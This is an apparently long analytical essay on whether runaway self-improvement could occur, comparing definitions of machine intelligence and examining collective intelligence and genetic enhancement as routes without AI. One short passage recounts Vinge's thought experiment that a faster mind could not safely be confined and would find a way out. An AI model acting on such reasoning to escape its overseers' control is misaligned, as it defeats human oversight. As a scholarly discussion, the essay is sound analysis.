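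Good's definition avoids the objection for a different reason: it requires the machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, so it needs a ranking for each activity but no overall ranking. Suppose a person scores 5 for mathematics and 8 for cooking, and a machine scores 9 and 2. Neither is more intelligent overall unless someone decides how much each skill counts. A machine that scores 9 for both, however, beats the person whatever the weights are. The runaway requires even less, because it depends only on skill at AI design. AI design involves several skills, but people can compare designers by the systems they produce.

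Riemer and Peter are right that a model can't change its own settings while it is running, and they count this as evidence that today's AI can't make itself more intelligent. But the machine in Good's main argument builds a successor and doesn't need to change itself. Their stronger point is that people still start and manage every round of training, so the machines are not yet carrying out the whole process.

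### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They say critics demand more of machines than of people. No person knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and people have false memories and make confident mistakes, so none of these faults can rule out general intelligence. They also argue that a mind doesn't need a body it can move. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

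Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. According to the authors, the best language models already meet the first two.

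The comment's weak point is its definition. Daily Nous reports that it starts from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who discussed the comment there, objected that it later dismisses tasks involving movement as an "anthropocentric bias", even though its own definition uses human beings as the standard. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, challenges the evidence. He argues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on standard tests doesn't establish general intelligence, because each test measures specific abilities under controlled conditions.

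Chen and colleagues also directly disagree with Chollet. Critics point out that language models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays just as well as one who took one year. That is convincing if intelligence means what a system can do now. Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, and would expect that player to learn the next game faster too.

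This dispute matters less to the prospect of an intelligence explosion than either side's language suggests. If Chen and colleagues are right, machines had reached human-level general intelligence by February 2026, when the feedback in AI research was, by Cunningham's estimate, still well below the self-sustaining level. General intelligence in their sense would not be enough to start an explosion. If they are wrong, AI research may or may not require the abilities that machines lack. For example, it would suffer if machines could not learn from the previous week's experiments, but not if they lacked a sense of smell.

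### Faster thinking and better thinking

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which means thinking faster than humans, from strong superhumanity, which means thinking in a new way. The distinction raises the question of whether speed alone would be enough. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He concluded that people could not safely confine a faster mind, even if it were no cleverer than their own.

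In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The speed form corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity and the quality form to his strong superhumanity, while the collective form fits neither well. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually create the other two. If so, the differences between them would matter mainly at the beginning.

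In theory, a faster mind can do more research in the same time. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than normal gets through ten years of thinking in less than four days. But if it starts a training run that takes 30 days, it has to wait for what feels like 82 years.

Scholars disagree about whether speed is part of intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a defining quality. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that speed could count, because if intelligence means behaviour that suits the circumstances, a good answer that arrives too late isn't intelligent behaviour. This dispute doesn't matter for the runaway, because a faster designer can finish the next machine sooner whether or not speed counts as intelligence.

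### Three test cases

Three imagined systems show where the measures disagree. The first proves famous theorems but can't do housework. It would fail the "coffee test" of entering a stranger's home and making coffee, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes. The second is an ordinary educated person's mind, run a thousand times faster. The third is a research institute with several hundred scientists, treated as a single agent.

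| Measure | Theorem prover | Fast human mind | Research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligence | No | Only if speed alone is enough | No; it isn't a machine |
| Imitation game | May pass, since the judge can't see it cook | Passes if it slows its replies | Passes, since people write the replies |
| Universal intelligence | Some score, but no pass mark | Same score as at normal speed | Probably scores above its members |
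| Chollet's learning efficiency | Depends on how it learned mathematics | Same as at normal speed | Could count as intelligent |
| Levels of AGI | Narrow, however deep | Higher only if speed counts | Above individual experts in its fields |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Possibly as low as 10 per cent | About the same as at normal speed | No higher than 100 per cent |
| Superintelligence, for Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No |

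If the theorem prover fails at housework only because it lacks hands, its AGI score doesn't drop, because the score leaves out physical skills. But it loses marks for reasoning and vision if it can't work out what to do in a kitchen. A system with no ability except mathematics would score 10 per cent.

A mind running at a thousand times normal speed falls far short of superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work, which would take this mind a century. Genewein and colleagues allow at most a year. The mind would still count as what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence.

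The institute is a difficult case for anyone who thinks of intelligence as belonging to an individual. Chollet notes that companies, and science as an institution, fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, but that people don't call them intelligent because they are not human-like enough. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes the institute because the definition requires a system far beyond any that already exists.

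None of these results shows whether a system could start runaway self-improvement. The theorem prover could do so if its mathematical ability carried over to AI research and it also had good judgement about which experiments to run. The fast mind would need to be good at AI research. An institute full of historians might be as intelligent as one full of computer scientists, but only the computer scientists could design a better AI.

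The imitation game and the AGI score are of little use to the runaway argument because neither measures anything above human level. Universal intelligence extends far beyond that level, but nobody can compute it and it doesn't account for time. Chollet's measure tests for something a good designer probably needs, but doesn't show whether the designer has everything else it needs. The Levels scheme would work if researchers applied its scale of depth to AI design alone and ignored breadth.

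"Recursive AI" is the closest fit among the published definitions. It is stricter than necessary, since a runaway might begin while people still did a small part of the work. It is also too loose, because a machine could build one much better system and then get stuck. A more direct test would give a system and its successor the same chips, budget and time, and compare the AI designers each builds.

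## The argument without AI, and groups of people as the test case

Good wrote about machines, but his reasoning applies to anything that can improve its own ability to think, including people, laboratories or a whole civilisation. If any of them could start runaway self-improvement, the singularity would not need AI.

### What a runaway needs

Without the word "machine", the argument depends on three conditions.

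A gain has to last and reach whoever makes the next improvement. A mathematician may spend forty years learning to think better, but most of that skill is lost when she dies unless she teaches it or writes it down.

The gain also has to improve the method that produced it, as in Chalmers's extendible methods. Reading glasses, for example, let scholars work for more years, but the extra work rarely leads to better glasses.

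Finally, the cycles have to be short enough for the gains to add up before diminishing returns nearly stop the process. If each cycle makes people 10 per cent more capable, their ability doubles in about 7.3 cycles. That takes about 180 years if a cycle lasts 25 years, roughly the time improved children take to grow up and improve the next generation, but less than two years if a cycle lasts three months.

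| Gain per cycle | Cycles to double | With 25-year cycles | With 3-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 7.3 | 180 years | Under 2 years |
| 10 per cent, then a tenth less each time | 12 | 300 years | 3 years |
| 10 per cent, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | About 620 | 15,500 years | 155 years |

In the second row, ability levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. Whether anyone alive at the start would see much change depends on how long each cycle takes.

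Raising ever cleverer children takes something like 25 years for each generation. An organisation can change its methods within months, so groups are a better test of whether a runaway could happen without AI.

### Vinge's four routes

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent by themselves. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might connect people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes made him more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive.

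That reasoning works best if the routes are independent. If each of four independent routes has a 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But Vinge noted that the first three depend on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 36 per cent.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be a "much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest problems in developing a human mind have already been solved. But a working design can still be hard to improve, and nobody can change a living brain and test it the same afternoon, as a programmer can with a program. Vinge was unsure that amplification would be safer than AI. People have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

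Vinge (2010) later changed the list in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk. He dropped biology as a separate route, remarking that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs", and added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors in everyday objects and in people.

### What "without AI" rules out

The strictest reading of "without AI" rules out computers altogether. That leaves education, better organisation and whatever biologists can do without computers.

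A looser reading allows computers as tools, such as databases and email, as long as people do the thinking. This condition has become hard to apply, because a scientist who asks a language model to analyse data is using a tool that does part of the thinking.

On the loosest reading, "without AI" rules out only a machine mind separate from people. Vinge's interfaces would then count as routes without AI, and so would his networks, at least at first. In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea that computers could become a "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power while the organic part of the mind supplies desires and goals. Nearly all of the reasoning in such a mind could be artificial, so the singularity it produced would be "without AI" in little more than name.

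### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The engineer Douglas Engelbart had a plan for improving how people make improvements. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's scientific research office, proposed a research programme to make people better at solving complex problems. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined this as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions.

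Engelbart called his strategy "bootstrapping". The researchers who built the tools would be the first to use them, so each improvement would help them make the next one. A team that wrote a better text editor, for example, would use it to write the next version. People would also have to change how they worked. He later described this as the "co-evolution" of tools with human skills, knowledge and procedures.

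Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute developed the mouse, a windowing system and shared-screen conferencing. He regarded these inventions as secondary results of his larger plan, and the computer "merely as a supportive tool". Bootstrapping therefore counts as "without AI" if that phrase allows computers as tools.

In principle, it also meets the first two conditions for a runaway, because tools last and the people who make them benefit from them. But although other laboratories and companies adopted the mouse and windows, no group of users kept pulling further ahead of everyone else, as a strong feedback loop would have allowed. This suggests that the gains were too small or the cycles too long.

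### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, applies a similar idea to the whole planet. He calls the network of all people and their computers a "global brain", with people and machines as the neurons and communication links as the synapses. In a brain, useful connections grow stronger. If links on the web did the same, the network could learn and find answers that no single person knows.

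Some evidence suggests that the network is becoming more closely integrated. In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, Engel and Malone (2018) used phi, a measure neuroscientists developed to study consciousness. A system has a high phi if its parts carry different information but are closely connected. They found that phi for the people and computers communicating on the Internet rose over six years. Four-person work groups with a higher phi performed better on a wide range of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with a higher phi wrote better articles.

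Those findings are correlations, and nobody measured whether the Internet as a whole had become better at solving problems. Closer connections also help rumours spread.

Vinge pointed out in 2010 that the human side of such a network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. Once the network has connected everyone, further growth has to come from better organisation or from machines. If it comes mostly from machines, the global brain gradually becomes AI.

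### Measuring the intelligence of a group

Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups have a similar factor. They divided 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

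Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, about as much as general intelligence does for individuals. A group's score was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence, with a correlation of 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

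Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women were better at reading emotions. Woolley and colleagues concluded that it would probably be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than an individual's.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disagreed. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), they reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across different tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone answered their criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Woolley's team later published a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies, with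 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found strong support for the factor. The best predictor of a group's score on the factor was how well members worked together, followed by their individual skill.

All 22 studies came from the team's own research, though. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, also reviewed work by other researchers and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects under study.

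In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) then ran an independent test with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted their results better than one, although 29 groups are too few to settle the question. Neither equal turn-taking nor skill at reading emotions was significantly related to the groups' scores.

The next table shows how well two measures predicted a group's performance on a separate task.

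| Study | Number of groups | Correlation with the group's test score | Correlation with members' average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, playing checkers | 40 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Woolley and colleagues, architectural design | 152 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 2021, combined studies | 857 for the group score, 366 for members' intelligence | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 2024, survival exercise | 29 | 0.11 | About 0.21 |

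A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. Rowe and colleagues also note that three earlier reviews found an average correlation of 0.28 between group performance and members' intelligence. On those figures, testing the whole group predicts its performance no better than testing the members one by one.

Even if the factor is real, these experiments provide little evidence about a runaway. Researchers measured small groups for a few hours, and nobody checked whether a group with a high score could use its ability to raise that score further. Some of the proposed improvements also have a limit. Once everyone speaks equally often, a group can't gain more by sharing the conversation more evenly.

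### Chollet's argument from civilisation

Civilisation has had much longer to improve itself than any experimental group. Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in things like books, computers and science. People use these to create better ones, so in his view the self-improving loop has been running for thousands of years. Yudkowsky answered him in "A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion" (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

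Chollet saw only linear progress from this loop. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He expected AI to contribute to progress, but he thought progress would stay linear.

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had already tried to explain why progress stays linear while the number of scientists grows exponentially. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each could put the same total effort into the best discoveries left. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that research gets exponentially harder, which cancels out the growth in scientists. By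 the same logic, a self-improving AI's progress would slow almost to a halt.

However, his figures don't fall exponentially. If each researcher's total shrank by the same factor, the third would collect about 120 points, not 246. The combined values after one, two and three researchers are 801, 1,111 and 1,357. These are very close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 we would expect if progress grew with the square root of effort.

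Under a square-root rule, exponential growth in effort still produces exponential progress, but at half the rate. An AI that worked faster in proportion to what it had already discovered would make steady progress until the pool of discoveries began to run out. The model therefore supports Chollet's view that there would be no explosion, but not his prediction of early stagnation, which he had collected no data to test.

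### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that civilisation contains many feedback loops, but he thought their speed mattered more than their existence. He pointed out that neutrons in a nuclear weapon also set off a positive feedback loop, and that the slow growth of investments or empires doesn't make it safe to stand next to one. This amounts to the third condition for a runaway, which is that the cycles must be short. Civilisation may keep its gains and use them to improve its methods, but its cycles are long.

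Part of the delay comes from the way people learn. Yudkowsky pointed out that each new human has to learn from scratch, whereas software can be copied. He broadly accepted that recent science had progressed linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a unified agent to have the same trouble.

Chollet had also claimed that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", and Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world GDP shows otherwise. The graph does refute the claim as Chollet worded it. But GDP measures what people produce, not how well they solve problems, and decades of growth at a few per cent a year, though exponential, are far too slow to count as an explosion.

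Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about whether human brains limit progress in AI. Chollet wrote that they were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster and had computers but could not do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress fivefold at most. He had no measurements to support either number, but even a much smaller effect from faster thinking would mean that brains are a bottleneck.

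Chollet's remaining argument was that no single AI could build a better one, because it takes a whole civilisation to build the first. Yudkowsky replied that Garry Kasparov had won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between them. The number of possible pairs also rises quickly with group size, from 10 among five people to 1,225 among fifty.

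The chess game is weak evidence about research in general, because thousands of scientists can each run a different experiment, while thousands of players cannot divide up the work of choosing a single move. Yudkowsky's other example, AlphaGo Zero, does show that one system can overtake a civilisation's accumulated skill, since the program surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and the program could find out who had won with very little computation, whereas an AI researcher may have to train an expensive model to find out whether an idea works.

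### Whether civilisation has already passed the threshold

In his 2005 slides, Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". A large firm is a more concrete example, since no individual could design a modern airliner alone. But Good's definition requires surpassing people at everything, and a firm doesn't. A committee rarely writes a better novel than the best novelist, and a firm that hired her would only equal her at writing novels.

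*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, meaning an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. An aircraft manufacturer has far more techne than any person, even if nobody who works there is unusually intelligent.

If techne is enough to count as superhuman, superhuman systems have existed for centuries without causing an explosion. If the intelligence threshold is the level at which a designer can produce a better designer, civilisation also passed it long ago, so passing it is not enough to cause an explosion. The scientists and engineers of 1926 trained their successors and left them better tools, and today's scientific community can design far more than theirs could.

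A defender of the threshold could insist that the designer must be a single mind, because the brains in a firm stay much the same while its tools improve. That would exclude civilisation, but also many of the systems that people now expect to cause an intelligence explosion, such as a company running millions of copies of an AI researcher.

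## Raising human intelligence by biology

Biology offers a way to change people's brains rather than their tools or organisations. Vinge put it last of the four routes on his 1993 list and noted that even this route depends indirectly on computer hardware. Geneticists need computers to read a person's DNA and compare it with that of many thousands of others, so biology counts as a route without AI only if using computers as tools is allowed.

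### How geneticists predict a test score

Most of this research measures intelligence by IQ, a score on a set of mental tests. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145. IQ misses much of what makes a good scientist, but it is easy to measure.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for research into raising human intelligence, puts the heritability of IQ above 70 per cent in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (October 2024). This doesn't mean that genes supply 70 of an average person's 100 points. Heritability can also change while everyone's genes stay the same. If all children went to equally good schools, one source of differences would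 disappear, so genes would account for a larger share of those that remained.

No common genetic variant has much effect on IQ by itself. Researchers compare many people's DNA with their test scores to find variants that go with slightly higher scores. A polygenic score adds up these small effects for one person. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, polygenic scores can be useful for populations but are less useful for predicting an individual's outcome. They also work best for people who resemble those in the original research.

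### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), an embryologist fertilises several eggs in a laboratory. Clinics can already take a cell from each embryo and check its DNA for single-gene diseases. Parents could use the same procedure to choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score for IQ. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is:

gain = (expected top score among n embryos) × (genetic spread between siblings) × (accuracy of the predictor)

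The first factor is measured in standard deviations. The highest of ten random values from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

For the second factor, the spread between siblings, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used 7.5 IQ points in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. This figure assumes a heritability of one half. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225, so genes would account for 112.5. About half of that genetic variance, 56.25, lies between siblings in the same family, and its square root is 7.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls this choice conservative and gives a range of 7 to 11 points.

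The last factor is the predictor's accuracy, which is the correlation between the predicted and the real genetic differences among siblings. A perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1. One with an accuracy of 0.3 explains 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the variance.

With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom's table has the same figure, which they got by simulating 10 million couples. At an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points. The formula gives these results for other numbers of embryos:

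| Embryos | Expected top score, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain at an accuracy of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 7.3 points |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. With a perfect predictor, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds about 7 IQ points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 6. The gain rises in direct proportion to the predictor's accuracy. Many couples who go through IVF have far fewer than ten usable embryos, and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a pregnancy.

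Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

### Why the real gains are smaller

In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used theory, simulated embryos and data from real families to estimate what parents could gain by screening embryos with the predictors of the time. They put the average gain at about 2.5 centimetres for height and 2.5 points for IQ, with wide margins around both figures. For ten embryos and a sibling spread of 7.5 IQ points, a gain of 2.5 points corresponds to a predictor accuracy of about 0.22.

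They also checked the predictions for height against 28 large families. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them, Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average. Guessing at random would find the tallest of ten siblings in about three families out of 28, so the scores had some predictive value. But a couple who paid to have the tallest of their possible children would usually not get that child. Predictors for height are also generally better than those for IQ.

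*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* lists several reasons for the shortfall. The scores have low predictive power, they work differently in different populations and environments, and sibling embryos have limited genetic diversity. The scores are also correlational, so a variant may be associated with high IQ without causing it. For example, parents who carry it may be richer on average and send their children to better schools. The variant would then help predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but it wouldn't help choose between two embryos who will grow up in the same home.

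More data will improve the predictors, but only up to a limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even an optimal predictor of this kind would gain about 6 IQ points with ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit at 9 points, based on an estimate that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variance in test scores. Much of the gap could come from using different values for the spread between siblings. A predictor that explains a third of the variance has an accuracy of about 0.57, for which the formula gives 6.6 points if the spread is 7.5 and 9.3 points if it is 10.6.

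### What companies sell

Companies already offer polygenic screening to IVF patients in some countries, mostly for disease risk (*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*). *How to Make Superbabies*, an article by a supporter of the technology, says Heliospect was the first company to offer selection specifically for enhancement. It says the service could add 3 to 7 points to a child's IQ, depending mainly on the number of embryos. The upper figure exceeds the 6 points that the more sceptical estimate gives for an ideal predictor and ten embryos.

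Nobody can yet check such claims directly, because the children would have to grow up and take tests, and researchers would need many of them to detect a difference of a few points. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says that polygenic screening is still experimental and that most of the data come from modelling instead of clinical outcomes.

The European Society of Human Genetics has called polygenic embryo screening unproven and unethical. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, cites warnings from several professional societies that the method isn't ready, and says that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care. In the UK, parents may screen embryos only to avoid serious inherited diseases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

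### Several generations in a dish

Repeated selection, usually called iterated embryo selection, would breed several generations in the laboratory before any child was born. Laboratory staff would choose the embryos with the highest scores, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technology in its current form in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the eggs and sperm would mature within six months, so ten rounds might take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary human generations.

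If each round added 3.5 points, ten rounds would add 35, or 115 with a perfect predictor. Those totals are too optimistic. After a few rounds, most of the embryos would carry the same favourable variants, leaving fewer differences to select from. The predictor would also become less reliable as the embryos' DNA became less like that of the people whose test scores researchers used to build it.

Repeated crossing within a small group also causes inbreeding. In a passage quoted in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest either starting with many donors or using much of the selection to remove harmful recessive genes. The resulting child would be less closely related to the intended parents, which Shulman and Bostrom think could deter them.

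The hardest step is making eggs and sperm. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but human cells have proved harder. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the nuclei discard half of their chromosomes. Some of the eggs developed into early embryos after fertilisation, but with the wrong sets of chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes.

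Benson-Tilsen identifies the main bottleneck as the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm have their own pattern of marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may not develop normally. In 2024 nobody fully understood the right pattern or how to produce it in a laboratory cell. *Iterated embryo selection* reports that the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm by 2033. That birth would involve one round and no selection for intelligence.

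Benson-Tilsen thinks geneticists already know enough about the genes. He starts from a polygenic score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, and rounds this down to a ninth, which means the score has a correlation of one-third with IQ. Selection that raised the score by 10 standard deviations would then raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. But the correlation is usually weaker among siblings than among unrelated people. He also assumes that the relationship holds far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it, since no living person has a polygenic score 10 standard deviations above the average.

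### Editing genes

Gene editing would change DNA directly, so a child could have variants that neither parent carries. *Embryo editing* gives an example using data from 2015, when the strongest variant in one large study shifted IQ by about half a point. Replacing the unfavourable version would therefore add half a point, as much as a round of embryo selection could achieve with the weak predictors of the time. Embryologists could make more than one edit, and thirty with equal effects would add 15 points.

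This calculation assumes that each variant causes the difference. Studies of this kind often find only a marker that people tend to inherit together with the true cause, and editing the marker would do nothing. Editing tools can also damage DNA. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of serious damage, thirty edits would harm about a quarter of the embryos.

Medicine is a long way from thirty edits for intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing drug designed for his own rare mutation. The drug corrected a single letter of DNA in liver cells, which absorb such drugs easily, and he won't pass the correction on to any children. His doctors also knew which error was making him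 dangerously ill, whereas anyone trying to raise IQ by editing would have to find many variants with tiny effects.

Editing genes in adult brains would be especially useful for a runaway because nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for the gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He says adults would gain less than embryos from the same edits because the edits would not reach every brain cell, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and the periods in childhood when the brain learns most easily have passed.

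### Drugs

Trials of stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy adults have found small improvements on some tests of attention and memory, and none on others. The effects wear off within hours or days. A stimulant may help a tired researcher do more work without making her more intelligent. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* similarly argues that it is hard even to find a good reason to think that any modest method will raise general intelligence at all.

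Benson-Tilsen dismisses cognitive drugs as "weaksauce". A principle he calls "Algernon's law" helps explain why they might disappoint. If a simple change to the brain raised intelligence without a drawback, and intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children, evolution would probably have made that change already. Any change that raises intelligence but hasn't already evolved should have a drawback or be one that evolution could not make.

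The law allows exceptions, because modern conditions differ from those in which people evolved. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous during a famine, but today a person with one could eat more. This is a reason to keep looking for better drugs, though the search has produced little so far. He considers a more ambitious treatment that would use the brain's own signalling molecules to restore a child's ability to learn, but says he hasn't studied it enough to know if it makes sense.

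### A century of rising test scores

Large populations have already gained more IQ points than one round of embryo selection could give them. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain, and better nutrition, longer schooling and more practice with abstract problems probably all contributed.

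Hanson used this rise against Vinge in their 1998 debate. He pointed out that scores had improved steadily instead of accelerating, even though people had found better ways to think and teach. If higher intelligence made people much better at raising intelligence, each generation should have gained more than the last. The rise has since slowed or reversed in several countries.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scores may not measure the ability that a runaway would depend on. Taken literally, a rise of 30 points, or two standard deviations, would mean that about one person in six now reaches a level that only one in 740 reached a century ago, which is hard to believe. Much of the rise was probably in particular skills, such as solving abstract puzzles. The Flynn effect therefore shows that test scores can rise a long way without a runaway, but not what would happen if underlying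 ability rose by the same amount.

### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

A runaway increase in intelligence needs gains that last, improve the method that produced them, and come in short cycles. Genetic gains can last because people pass on their genes, but each cycle would take decades. A child chosen as an embryo in 2027 might begin independent research in the mid-2050s. Her ideas about genetics could then improve embryo selection for the next generation, who would contribute their own ideas in the 2080s.

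If every couple chose the best of ten embryos for four generations, or about a century, selection would add 46 points with a perfect predictor and 14 with one that had an accuracy of 0.3. In the second case, scores would rise about half as fast as they did in the twentieth century.

Each round of iterated selection could take only months, which would speed up breeding but not research. The same scientists, no more intelligent than before, would carry out the first round and the tenth, because the children produced by selection could not help improve the process until they had grown up. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* favours the genetic route but concedes that it can benefit only future children and is harder to refine through repeated trials than engineering methods are.

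Even with short cycles, a more intelligent geneticist might not achieve a larger gain than her predecessor. A predictor's accuracy can't exceed 1, and improving it takes DNA and test scores from more people as well as good ideas. Once everyone has the best existing variants, further progress requires designing new ones, which is much harder than copying what already works in other people.

Hanson's main objection to enhancement is that people take the easiest gains first. He argued in 1998 that students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year adds less. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

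In *Value Explosions Are Rare*, Hanson largely agrees with an economist named Bryan, who sees no sign that very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence become more intelligent themselves. "If they can't do it, who can?" Bryan asks. But psychologists have never had a tool that could change an adult brain very much, so their failure is weak evidence of what someone with a good method of gene editing could do.

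Hanson's broader argument fits the genetic evidence better. Choosing among more embryos brings smaller and smaller gains, and repeated selection eventually runs out of useful variants. But intelligence could still increase greatly before then. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. That would be an enormous change even if the population's children were no more intelligent than their parents.

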